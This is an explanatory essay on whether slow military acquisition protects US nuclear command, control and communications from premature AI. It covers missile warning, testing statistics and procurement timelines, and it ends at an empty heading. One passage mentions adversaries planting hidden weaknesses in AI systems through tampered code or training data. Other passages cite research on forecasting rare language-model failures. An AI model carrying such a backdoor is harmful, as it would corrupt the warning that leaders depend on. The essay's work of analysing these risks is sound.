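# Does slow military acquisition protect nuclear command from premature AI?

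## Nuclear command, AI and the argument that slowness protects

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures and equipment a state uses to detect a nuclear attack, inform its leader and carry the leader's orders to its nuclear forces. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Much of the American equipment dates from the Cold War, and the military is partway through replacing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that sustaining and modernizing NC3 will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

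The replacement is slow as well as expensive. Acquisition, the process by which a military decides on, pays for, develops, tests and fields equipment or software, takes many years for systems of this kind, and AI has changed a great deal in less time. One reassuring argument is that if NC3 can adopt new technology only at the speed of military procurement, AI whose failures nobody yet understands will not reach nuclear command soon, and engineers will know how any AI fails by the time it arrives. Whether this is right depends on how NC3 works, what AI it already contains, and several assumptions that are easy to leave unstated.

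### What NC3 has to do

The Pentagon's handbook divides the work of NC3 into five functions. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, explains each one. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about friendly and enemy forces. Planning means producing and revising the plans for using nuclear weapons. Decision-making covers the assessment and consultation that happen when leaders consider using or moving the weapons. Force direction means carrying out decisions to launch, stop or disable weapons, and preventing unauthorized use. Force management is the everyday work of assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces.

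The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the executive branch's periodic statement of nuclear policy, has a differently worded list, reproduced in Hays (2026), *On the Precipice*. The review lists warning as a separate function and calls the planning function "adaptive nuclear planning". Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, take the word "adaptive" as a sign that AI tools could one day keep generating and reordering strike options as intelligence comes in. One adjective is weak evidence for that, but their interpretation does show where people expect AI to be used.

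The number of systems that perform these functions is uncertain. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote of "what some estimate as 250" ground, space and airborne systems, while the May 2025 edition of its *Defense Primer* gave the number as 204. The difference is more likely to come from a change in counting than from 46 new systems in eight months. The systems include satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, large ground radars, fixed and flying command posts, hardened communications satellites, undersea cables, ordinary telephone lines, and very-low-frequency transmitters whose signals reach submerged submarines. Most of them also serve conventional forces.

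Nobody designed the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system as a whole, and specialists often call it a "patchwork". Cortino and Murphy describe how the United States and Canada finished a line of Arctic radars in 1957 to detect Soviet bombers, just as the Soviet Union developed a missile that those radars could not detect. The Air Force responded with a missile-warning radar network in 1961 and warning satellites in the 1970s. NC3 equipment last had a significant upgrade in the 1980s.

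Every part of the nuclear command patchwork must meet a requirement officials call "always/never". Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even during an attack, and must never go off by accident or without the president's authority. These two requirements conflict. An extra check before launch helps with "never", but it hurts "always" if it fails during an attack.

The "never" half also has a gap that matters for AI. Locks, codes and authentication procedures stop unauthorized launches, but they cannot stop a launch that a president orders in response to a false warning, because that order is fully authorized. Preventing such a launch depends on the quality of the warning and on the time and judgement of the people who receive it.

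### One missile warning, from sensor to president

If a missile left a silo in Russia, an American satellite would detect the infrared glow of its engines within minutes, and ground stations would process the signal. The next steps are partly public because the Nautilus Institute, a research group, made a freedom-of-information request and obtained a 2011 instruction on missile warning from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) examines it in detail. (Peter Hayes directs the institute and is not the Peter Hays cited above.) The government redacted parts of the document and may since have replaced it, though Hayes thinks the basic design still holds.

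STRATCOM's instruction divides warning into three steps. Detection means picking a real event out of background noise such as aurora, solar glare and known satellites. Discrimination means working out from the launch point, direction and other features whether the event threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means sending the result to the command centers. STRATCOM concedes in the same passage that adjusting the system changes the rate of mistaken reports but can never eliminate them.

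After its boost phase, as the missile coasts through space, ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain begin to track it. This second detection is part of a practice called dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service defines as drawing on "two independent information sources using different physical principles", typically infrared satellites and radar. Something that causes a false reading on an infrared sensor, such as sunlight at an odd angle, is unlikely to cause a matching one on radar at the same moment. Confirmation takes time because the missile must first come within the radar's range.

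It is a little unclear how strictly the practice binds the system. Saltini and colleagues write that in the United States an alert goes out only after two independent kinds of sensor agree. Under the instruction that Hayes analyses, a sensor crew can notify the command centers on its own evidence, and the sources are compared afterwards. The two accounts are consistent if "alert" in the first means the assessment that reaches national leaders. Coverage is also incomplete. In 2011 STRATCOM rated a type of sensor green if it covered at least 75 percent of the threat area, so a green rating could still leave up to a quarter of that area without a second kind of confirmation.

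Dual phenomenology also protects only the stage at which it operates. Data from both kinds of sensor flow into one system, Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment, which combines them into a judgement on whether an attack is under way. The sensors' independence would not protect against an error in the software that combines their data. AI's advocates most often recommend it for this job of combining data.

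People enter the chain at this point. Hayes writes that the commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches over North American airspace, judges whether North America is under attack. The commander's staff correlates the reports and joins emergency conferences with the other command centers. The division of labour behind the commander has since changed. In its *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, from autumn 2025, before Correll took over STRATCOM, the Senate Armed Services Committee notes that US Space Command now has the sensors and the Missile Warning Center, while STRATCOM is still responsible for the integrity of the combined system.

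If the warning survives these checks, it goes to the president. By then, software has computed trajectories, likely impact points and time remaining, and it can lay out response options and their consequences. If the president decides to launch, other software assembles the authenticated order, which goes to silos, bombers and submarines, through relay aircraft if necessary. None of this software decides whether to launch, as Saltini and colleagues stress, but it prepares nearly all the information the president has for that decision.

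The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on the command of nuclear forces estimates that a missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Detection, communication and the launch itself use up much of that time, and analysts estimate that the president would have fewer than 10 minutes to take in the warning, review the options and choose one. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) repeats the estimate. The ten-minute limit applies only if the president wants to launch before the incoming missiles destroy American weapons or the command system. A president willing to wait for the first explosions has more time and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, a smaller risk of responding to a false alarm, but would have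 to accept any damage from a real attack.

Hayes describes a second kind of warning, for short-range missiles in a war zone. American commanders want these reports as fast as possible and accept more false ones, because a soldier who takes cover for nothing has lost little. Warning of an attack on the United States has to be nearly free of error, yet both kinds of warning use the same satellites and some of the same ground stations. In peacetime, war-zone crews must take two separate actions before a missile report goes out, but their commander may loosen this safeguard in a crisis by requiring only one.

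### Three kinds of AI, and which of them NC3 already has

The phrase "AI in nuclear command" is used for three technologies that fail in different ways. The oldest is a program that follows fixed rules written by people, such as raising an alert if a heat signature passes a set threshold. The same input always gives the same output, and engineers can read the rules and test them. A machine learning program instead extracts patterns from many examples and applies them to new data, for instance to find missile launchers in satellite images or oddities in a radar feed. Because people don't write its rules, they can't simply read them, and it may do badly when conditions differ from those in its examples. That is a problem for nuclear warning because no one has recordings of a real large-scale missile attack. Generative models, including the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce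 new text, images or plans. In NC3 they would most naturally serve as decision support, meaning software that summarises, assesses or recommends but does not act. They can produce fluent statements that are false.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems have used fixed-rule AI for decades. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, state that missile-warning systems rely on it to identify a launch and its trajectory before human operators check the result. The argument that slow procurement keeps AI out of nuclear command can therefore apply only to newer kinds of AI.

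Public sources are less clear about machine learning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a workshop report, says the United States uses rule-based AI in several parts of its nuclear forces and is "likely exploring" machine learning. A background paper in the same publication, by Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson, says the military has used "narrow AI tools" for years in signals intelligence and early warning, both inside and outside the NC3 process. Both statements can be true because "narrow" covers rule-based and learned systems.

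A more concrete case is Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a single picture. The data was previously held in separate systems. Mishra and Reiner present Pathfinder as an example of machine learning that improves early warning. They do not show that it feeds the formal missile assessment that goes to the president, and it may instead support NORAD's work of watching for aircraft. Pathfinder is therefore good evidence that machine learning is used in work closely related to nuclear warning, but weaker evidence that it is used in nuclear warning itself.

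There is no public evidence of generative models in NC3 itself. Saltini and colleagues nevertheless consider it "highly likely" that cutting-edge AI is being integrated, and they cite agreements that gave the American nuclear weapons laboratories access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These agreements are weak evidence because the laboratories design and maintain warheads and do research, but do not run missile warning or transmit orders. Saltini and colleagues also expect AI in a new Navy data link, although its manufacturer does not mention AI. They acknowledge that they are drawing inferences from limited information because so much of the subject is secret, and their conclusions are best treated as educated guesses.

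The military's plans are easier to document. Mishra and Reiner observe that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not directly mention AI. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, told the Senate that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop, meaning that a person must take a positive action before the system's result has effect. Cotton also spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward bringing AI into the nuclear systems architecture, which implies that a gap remained. Correll, now an admiral and Cotton's successor, told STRATCOM's 2026 symposium that the Pentagon was modernizing NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems. Salem's trade-press report of the speech, *STRATCOM*, lists these as separate items, so the speech does not show that AI is going into NC3.

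In the most recent outside assessment, a June interview titled *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) describe nuclear uses of AI as "clearly taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense. They note that some work continues, such as on the cybersecurity of NC3. The department is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, where AI tools have already supported the American campaign in Iran.

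### A window to set the rules first

The workshop behind the Federation of American Scientists' publication comes closest to the argument that slowness protects, though it reached a different conclusion. On 27 February 2025 the Federation and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, brought together 30 people from government, universities, think tanks and funders for a day of unclassified discussion. The participants observed that NC3 modernization was at an early stage and that much of the system was too old to support AI in operations immediately. They saw this as a window for the government to decide where AI would help and where its risks would be unacceptable, and to write those decisions into the design of the new systems.

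The participants also knew of no official guidance on putting AI into NC3, no metrics for judging a proposal, and no process for comparing AI with other ways of reaching the same goal. Because the meeting was unclassified, rules may exist that they could not discuss or did not know about. The goal they discussed most was giving the president more time to decide. Changes in doctrine might achieve that with less risk, and AI might instead leave less time, because fast machine analysis could push leaders to decide faster.

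There was a fair amount of agreement on where the risk lies. Using AI for predictive maintenance and logistics seemed safe, and many thought it would improve them. Using it for planning, targeting and decision support seemed dangerous, because the stakes are high, real data are scarce and a person under time pressure cannot check the output. Several participants raised automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

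Participants disagreed about what was holding AI back. Those with government experience blamed outdated equipment and missing appropriations. They also said that people who work on NC3 are unwilling to take risks with it, and that older national leaders might trust AI less. Others replied that leaders are often keener on AI than their staff. If so, the staff's caution protects nuclear command only until a leader overrules it.

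### The argument in five premises

The claim that slow acquisition protects nuclear command from premature AI requires five things to be true. A system is premature here if the military fields it before learning how often and in what ways it fails, or before training users to handle those failures.

1. AI reaches nuclear decisions through formal acquisition.
2. That process is slow and will stay slow.
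3. People use the time to find faults or to set rules.
4. The old equipment is no more dangerous in the meantime.
5. Slowness, and not a deliberate decision, is what keeps risky automation out.

The first two premises establish that there is a delay. The third and fourth add that the delay does some good and has few drawbacks, and the fifth attributes that good to slowness. None of the authors discussed above defends all five premises. Each supports part of the argument, often with a qualification that the full argument would have to drop.

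Correll's answers to the Senate support the first premise in part. The Navy, the Air Force and the other services remain responsible for providing NC3 equipment, and Correll did not think that STRATCOM's own NC3 office should have the power to buy systems. AI therefore has few ways to enter NC3 through formal acquisition. But Wolfsthal and Stephenson write that as ordinary computing comes to depend on AI for basic functions, AI "may blend by default" with core NC3 systems without anyone having to propose it. Workshop participants added that nuclear and conventional forces share systems, so an AI analysis made for conventional purposes could end up being used for nuclear ones.

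There is plenty of testimony that the second premise holds at present. Cortino and Murphy blame divided responsibilities for the difficulty of speeding up modernization. They report cost and schedule overruns and expect a replacement for the president's airborne command post to be operational in the mid to late 2030s. Mishra and Reiner list slow-changing doctrine, training and organization among the factors that could delay military AI. Neither pair predicts that the slowness will last, and Correll promised the Senate faster delivery of NC3 systems.

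The workshop's participants endorsed the third premise only conditionally, saying the time would be valuable if the government used it. They found that guidance and metrics were missing, which suggests that the government had mostly not used the time as of early 2025.

On the fourth, Correll told the senators that NC3 remains "assured, reliable, resilient, and credible". In the same document, Correll also listed the continued aging of systems among the growing risks to STRATCOM's ability to carry out its plans. Cortino and Murphy call much of the architecture antiquated and its reliability open to question. Saltini and colleagues go further, writing that the Cold War systems no longer meet today's requirements.

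The fifth premise has the least support. Mishra and Reiner report that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. That preference is a choice about which systems to allow, and the reluctance to take risks that workshop participants described is also a form of choice. Scharre and Depp's account suggests another cause, that the department is putting its AI effort elsewhere for now. The department can change its priorities much faster than it can replace a radar network.

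## When a delay makes a system safer and when it does not

The argument that slow acquisition protects nuclear command depends largely on how well people use the delay and how dangerous the old equipment is until its replacement arrives. A delay can make people less safe as easily as safer.

A system is premature if testers and users know too little about its failures when the military puts it into operational use. The age of the technology matters little. A program left unused for ten years is as premature as on the day its developers finished it, but thorough testing and crew practice may make a program ready within a year.

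A safety buffer is a delay before fielding that lowers the total risk of a serious failure. The total includes whatever goes wrong with the old equipment in the meantime, so a delay can improve the new system and still not be a buffer. A gate is a rule that blocks fielding until the system meets a stated condition, however long that takes. Both keep a system out of service for a while, but faster acquisition can remove a buffer without weakening a gate. If a reform cuts the time needed to buy warning software from twelve years to three, it removes nine years of delay and any protection they gave. A rule that no machine learning program may feed missile warning until it passes a particular test would be as strict as before.

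### Three ways to spend the time

During a delay, a program can sit idle, test the system, or write rules and train users. Most programs do some of each.

During idle waiting, nobody learns anything about the new system while it waits for an appropriation, a contractor or a part. Companies and universities keep finding out how AI fails in the meantime, but the military can use only some of what they learn. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee study for the Department of the Air Force, concluded that the department could not simply adopt commercial tools for maintaining and retesting AI models, because its security needs and its poor connections in the field differ too much from the conditions those tools are built for.

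Testing lets engineers find and repair faults, and the early gains can be very large. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, reproduces data from an experiment on a program that was repaired repeatedly. The program failed on 98 percent of inputs after one repair, 0.26 percent after three, and 0.08 percent after six.

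Rules and training can lower the danger without any change to the software, because a wrong output usually becomes a serious failure only if people act on it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists "calibrated trust", meaning that users rely on a system about as much as its performance deserves, among the things to test early. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a policy memo on AI in nuclear command, recommends tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. A tired crew on duty may accept errors that it would catch when rested and in a classroom.

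### A simple model of delay

Suppose the old system produces serious failures at an average rate of *a* per year, and the new system would produce them at rate *b* if the military fielded it today. If the military waits *D* years instead, the new system will enter service with a failure rate of *c*, which may be lower than *b* or the same. The comparison covers failures over the next *H* years.

Fielding now gives *bH* expected failures. Waiting gives *aD* from the old system during the delay and *c*(*H* − *D*) from the new one afterwards. Waiting is therefore safer when

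(*b* − *c*)(*H* − *D*) > (*a* − *b*)*D*

The left side is the safety gained by waiting, once the new system is in service, and the right side is the safety lost by keeping the old system until then.

This example uses invented numbers. The period is 30 years, the delay is 10 years, and the new system would fail 3 times per thousand years if fielded now. The table gives the expected number of serious failures for two versions of the old system, with failure rates of 4 and 2 per thousand years.

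| Choice | Old system fails 4 times per 1,000 years | Old system fails 2 times per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Field the new system now | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Wait idly (new system still at 3) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Wait and repair faults (new system down to 1) | 0.06 | 0.04 |

If people learn nothing during the delay, *c* equals *b* and the left side of the inequality is zero. The delay then helps only if the old system is safer, so the premise about old equipment matters a great deal. If the old system is less safe, a delay helps only if people learn enough to offset the added risk of keeping it. In the first column, those lessons must bring the new system's rate below 2.5 for the ten-year delay to improve safety.

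A longer delay does not by itself add protection, because nearly all the benefit comes from the repairs and each further year adds exposure to the old system. If the wait lasts twenty years, even a repaired system with a rate of 1 only breaks even with fielding now, at 0.09. If engineers could find the same faults in two years, the total would fall to about 0.04.

The model understates the case for early fielding because it assumes that nobody learns anything from using the new system. Suppose engineers learned as much from ten years of use as from ten years of testing, so that the failure rate fell from 3 to 1 after a decade in service. Fielding now would then give 0.05 expected failures, compared with 0.06 for waiting. This is a good reason to field software early when its failures do little harm. It is a weaker reason in missile warning, where use would mostly reveal small, common faults,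 and the failures that matter are too dangerous to allow for the sake of learning. A compromise is to run the new program beside the old one without showing the new program's output to the crew. According to the National Academies, some makers of self-driving cars do something related when they record the moments when the AI and the human driver disagree.

The model also assumes that the new system enters service when the delay ends, but a gate can reject it. If the new system is equally likely to have a rate of 1 or 5, its average is still 3. If the old system's rate is 4, five years of testing that revealed the new system's rate but fixed nothing would lower the expected total from 0.09 to about 0.08, because the military would keep the old system if the new one's rate was 5. Designing a test that can distinguish a rate of 1 from a rate of 5 is the hard part.

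Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) come close to a working deployment gate in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Their procedure runs an AI system on a series of tasks and, after each one, updates an upper limit on the chance that the next task will produce a kind of failure not yet seen. Testing stops when the limit falls below a chosen threshold, and the guarantee holds even though testers check the result after every task. On records of AI coding agents, with perfect labelling of failures, it took about 3,000 sessions on average to bring the limit below 10 percent. A nuclear warning system would need a far lower threshold, and the procedure does not limit the chance of failures that testers have already seen but not repaired.

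### How little a clean record proves

Ten years without trouble is weak evidence that a system is safe from rare failures. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than *p*, testers need this chance to be 5 percent or less, which takes about 3/*p* successful trials in a row when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. Drug regulators use it to set an upper limit on the rate of side effects that no patient in a trial suffered, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes.

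Testers need 300,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000. If a warning system judged, say, 1,000 events a year, that many trials would take 300 years.

If the only evidence is ordinary use, *T* years without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3/*T* per year, regardless of how many events occur each year. Ten years without a failure show that a system probably fails less than about once every three years. Ruling out the invented rate of 3 per thousand years would take a thousand years without a failure.

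Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem on a larger scale. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, found that existing test fleets would need to drive for tens and sometimes hundreds of years to demonstrate their reliability. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the study, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the death rate) to show with 95 percent confidence that they match a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Car companies can put more cars on the road, but the United States has only one national missile-warning system.

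The old equipment's safety needs evidence too. No false warning has led to a nuclear launch since the Air Force's missile-warning radar network appeared in 1961, but 65 years without one rule out only a rate above about one launch in 22 years. Even that limit is generous, because the equipment has changed too much for the record to describe a single system. The false alarms that did occur are more informative than the absence of a war.

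The rule of three limits what people can prove by testing, but testing can still improve a system well past the point where anyone can measure the improvement. The NASA data show how fast a few repairs can bring a failure rate down. A well-used delay may therefore make *c* much smaller than *b* even if nobody is sure what *c* is.

Near misses offer a partial way around the limit, because some successful trials come closer to failure than others and a plain count of successes leaves that out. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that scores how likely each test input is to produce a bad output, then extrapolates from the highest scores to a much larger number of uses. In the cases that concerned misuse, forecasts for 90,000 samples made from 900 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. But *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer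 and Niekum, 2026) found that on real user prompts marked as toxic, the same method underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models tested. The paper points out that no forecaster can succeed from common inputs alone when a model's behaviour on them gives little hint of how it handles rare ones. In missile warning, a real attack is the rare input, so forecasts made from routine data could fail in the same way.

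Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial test settings, this cut the squared forecasting error by factors of 14 to 60. But the training checks forecasts against a large set of inputs that must include the rare kind, and for a nuclear attack those inputs would have to come from simulation.

### What simulated attacks can and cannot supply

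Simulation is the obvious way to test a system when real events are rare, and for some systems it works very well. Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion over ten hours of operation, if each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second needs more than a million years of testing. A program that handles one input a day needs 1.3 years, and one that handles an input a month needs 16 days. A system that acts rarely has few chances to fail, so a computer can quickly simulate all the inputs it would handle in its lifetime.

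This seems encouraging for attack warning, since real attacks are very rare, but Butler and Finelli add two cautions: slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and somebody has to decide whether each answer was right. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) take up the second problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They write that computers have become fast and cheap enough for very long simulated tests, so the doubt is now less about the number of trials than about whether the test set-up and whatever judges the answers can be trusted.

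A simulated nuclear attack may not resemble a real one. Engineers can model the heat and path of a known missile with some confidence, but they know much less about how an opponent would time a large attack, what decoys or jamming would come with it, or which American sensors would already be damaged. An AI program that trains on simulated attacks and passes a test on more of them may have learned only how the simulator behaves. To prevent this, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI (trials by real users under realistic conditions), requires a separate test set that developers never see, with examples unlike the training data. But that set may be synthetic. If it comes from the same intelligence estimates as the training data, it will contain the same mistakes, and hiding it from developers won't fix them.

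Cyber defence offers some evidence on how much this matters, because researchers there also train detectors on simulated attacks. *On the use of neurosymbolic AI for defending against cyber attacks* (2024) reports that promising results on synthetic data tend not to carry over to real use, and that programs that look for unusual events often raise many false alerts. The comparison is imperfect because cyber defenders often never find out whether a suspicious event was an attack, while a missile-warning crew learns within the hour whether warheads arrived. Missile warning therefore has good data on false warnings, and engineers can quickly test a system on years of real sensor recordings from quiet days. But those recordings don't include a crisis, with unusual launches, jamming and forces on alert, when a false warning would be most dangerous.

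Li and colleagues' procedure allows the test tasks to differ from real use only if the testers know how they differ, and nobody can know that for a nuclear war.

### Why one round of testing may not be enough

A delay before fielding suits equipment that stays the same afterwards. Fixed-rule software comes fairly close, and the Pentagon's guidebook treats it as "just software" that standard methods can test. Machine learning fits less well. According to the guidebook, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, whose outputs can change sharply after a small change in input, and frequent changes to a system make it hard to generalize from earlier tests.

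The military cannot simply leave a learned model alone, because the world changes around it. The National Academies committee considered it certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data, and concluded that the military must keep monitoring, retraining and retesting them. The Air Force customarily does development testing, then operational testing, then fielding. According to the committee, this sequence was not designed for AI and fails when applied to it. A retrained model is in some respects a new program. Even retraining on identical data can produce a different model, as the Department of Defense notes in its manual.

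When a system is updated, how much the evidence from the old version still counts depends on how confident engineers are that the update made nothing worse. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, presents a statistical model of this. The model combines the old evidence with a stated degree of confidence about how the failure rates of the two versions are related, and calculates how much new testing is needed to support a given claim. Engineers can often justify that confidence for a small repair to readable code, but it is harder to justify after a change to millions of learned parameters.

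The 2024 manual requires operational testing to keep pace with changes to the model and to continue after fielding. As issued, though, it excluded generative AI and reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding good sequences of choices) because procedures for testing them were not yet mature. Delaying a system does not allow much operational testing if there is no agreed way to test the technology it uses.

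### Where the model breaks down

The model counts all "serious failures" equally, but a warning system can fail by reporting an attack that isn't happening or by missing one that is. Making the alarm more sensitive reduces missed attacks but adds false warnings. Suppose the old system's rate of 4 consists of 3 false warnings and 1 missed attack, and the new system's rate of 3 consists of 1 false warning and 2 missed attacks. The new system has fewer failures in total, but it is worse overall if a missed attack counts for more than twice as much as a false warning.

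People who accept every number in the model can still reasonably disagree about that weight, and so about whether to wait. A missed attack does not necessarily disarm the United States, since submarines at sea could still fire, while a false warning that leads to a launch starts a war. But officials who care most about deterrence may regard any doubt about detection as dangerous. Some scholars cited in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) expect AI to make early warning both more accurate and faster, which would give leaders more time. If AI reduced both missed attacks and false warnings, the weight would no longer matter and idle delay would simply be a loss.

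Nobody knows *a*, *b* or *c*, and the rule of three suggests that nobody will soon. This affects gates as well as delays. A gate that required proof of a one-in-a-billion failure rate would never open, and officials under pressure might replace it with a softer condition without admitting it. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that where society can accept a less strict requirement, at least early in a system's life, officials should openly treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk rather than stretch the technical evidence. A more workable gate would require tests that people can carry out, such as replays of past sensor data, trials with tired crews, and attempts by a skilled team to deceive the system.

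An adversary can also change a system's failure rates on purpose. The Federation's memo warns that someone could plant a hidden weakness in an AI system by tampering with its code or training data, or distort early-warning analysis with misleading inputs. A system that has never failed by accident may fail the first time somebody tries to make it fail. Li and colleagues explain that if a failure rate can change arbitrarily between one trial and the next, past trials give no information about the next one, and no rule for when to stop testing can work. Their own method avoids this problem because the chance of meeting an unseen kind of failure can only decrease as testers see more kinds. That holds only if real use stays the same, and an opponent has a strong incentive to change it.

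Delay gives American testers time to attack the new system themselves, but it also gives opponents more time to study the old one. It can even make the new system worse if the opponent's weapons change while the design stays fixed, as happened with the Arctic radars of 1957, which could not detect the new Soviet missile. An AI program trained on today's missiles and fielded ten years from now could have the same problem, with a rate *c* higher than *b*.

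## How long nuclear command systems take and where the time goes

Major American weapon programs take about twelve years from official start to first operational use. How much that protects nuclear command depends on how much of the time is spent finding faults rather than waiting for money, parts or a rocket. Outsiders can only partly separate the two, but the available records point fairly clearly in one direction.

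### One warning satellite, step by step

The Next Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared program, or Next-Gen OPIR, will replace the satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch. Two of the new satellites will sit in geosynchronous orbit, where they stay above the same part of the Earth, and two will pass over the poles. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, tracks the program's progress.

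Acquisition starts with a requirement, a statement of what the system must do. In this case the military needed a successor to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), whose satellites it began deploying in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service. Military leaders can reject a requirement or reduce it later. For example, the Air Force dropped five of 25 planned capabilities from a new radar for the B-52, a bomber that carries nuclear weapons, after awarding the contract.

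The service then asks for money. The Secretary of Defense or the White House can leave the program out of the budget request, and Congress can refuse to fund it. Congress can also keep a program going. When the Department of Defense announced in 2025 that it would cancel the E-7A radar aircraft, Congress barred the department from spending appropriated money on the cancellation.

An official called the milestone decision authority must approve the plan before the government awards the main contracts, and also decides on later steps such as the start of production. Lockheed Martin is building the two geosynchronous satellites and Northrop Grumman the two polar ones. A losing bidder on a government contract can protest to GAO, and the protest usually suspends work until GAO decides.

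During development, engineers build the system and test it, first in pieces and then as a whole. The contractor and the program office run most of this developmental testing. In January 2026, for example, Northrop Grumman's program finished testing a polar satellite's sensor in a chamber that simulates the temperatures and vacuum of space. A bad result can halt work, but the program office normally decides whether it does. A separate Pentagon office of developmental testers advises on large programs.

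Cybersecurity has its own sequence of tests. Testers first look for known weaknesses with the program's cooperation, then attack the system with techniques a real opponent might use, and repeat both when real users operate it. An official must also authorize the system to operate, and can refuse. The geosynchronous satellites received authorization in October 2025, in a year when the program ran four developmental cybersecurity tests and reported no significant findings.

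In operational testing, the system's real users try it. The law requires this testing before mass production, according to the watchdog group POGO. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress but has no veto, so officials may go ahead despite an unfavorable report. According to DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report*, live tests of all combat scenarios are "simply not feasible", so testers also rely on models and simulations.

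A system that carries nuclear warnings or orders may also need nuclear certification, the formal finding that it meets the safety, security and control standards for nuclear use. Hays describes a rigorous check that the system will do exactly what its designers intend, even in a crisis or under attack, without adding ambiguity or error to the chain of command. SBIRS and the hardened satellites that carry launch orders have this certification. The rules are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how long certification takes, how often systems fail it, or who can refuse it.

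Finally, the military accepts the system and declares an initial operational capability, which usually means that some units have the equipment and can operate and maintain it.

Many people can stop a warning satellite program, but only some of them are looking for faults. A dispute over a requirement, a budget or a contract can delay a program for years without anyone learning how the system fails.

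### Durations, and how software compares

GAO counted 75 major programs in its 2026 assessment. The 43 that had reached initial operational capability took an average of 132 months (11 years) from program start. Another 17 had not yet reached it and were expected to take 149 months on average. The other 15 had no date or a classified one. The date for the E-130J, the Navy's next aircraft for relaying orders to submarines, is classified.

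The gap between 132 and 149 months does not prove that acquisition is slowing down. Slow programs stay unfinished longer, so they are overrepresented in any list of unfinished programs. GAO still expects the average to rise, because eight programs delayed internal milestones such as operational testing in the past year without moving their final dates, which makes those dates hard to believe. The count of months also leaves out any years that pass before a program officially starts.

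Software is supposed to move faster. Programs on one route, the middle tier of acquisition, are meant to finish rapid prototyping or fielding within five years. Of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technology, and several ended without producing anything the military could field.

FORGE, the program for the ground software that will process data from the Next-Gen OPIR missile-warning satellites, spent its five years on the middle tier and then moved to a separate software pathway to develop and deliver an operational version. Only three of the large programs GAO surveyed use that pathway, too few for a meaningful average. Being a software program did not make FORGE quick, at least at first. But software programs can release new versions far more often than anyone can launch satellites, and an AI tool for combining sensor data would more naturally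 go into FORGE than into a satellite. The twelve-year average is therefore a poor guide to how long such a tool would take to arrive.

Software can also delay the hardware it runs on. Software makes up about 5 percent of the geosynchronous satellite program's cost, or $318 million. But the company building the satellites' sensor payload reported a cost overrun of about $340 million, which it blamed on software complexity and engineering problems.

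### Three systems, planned and actual

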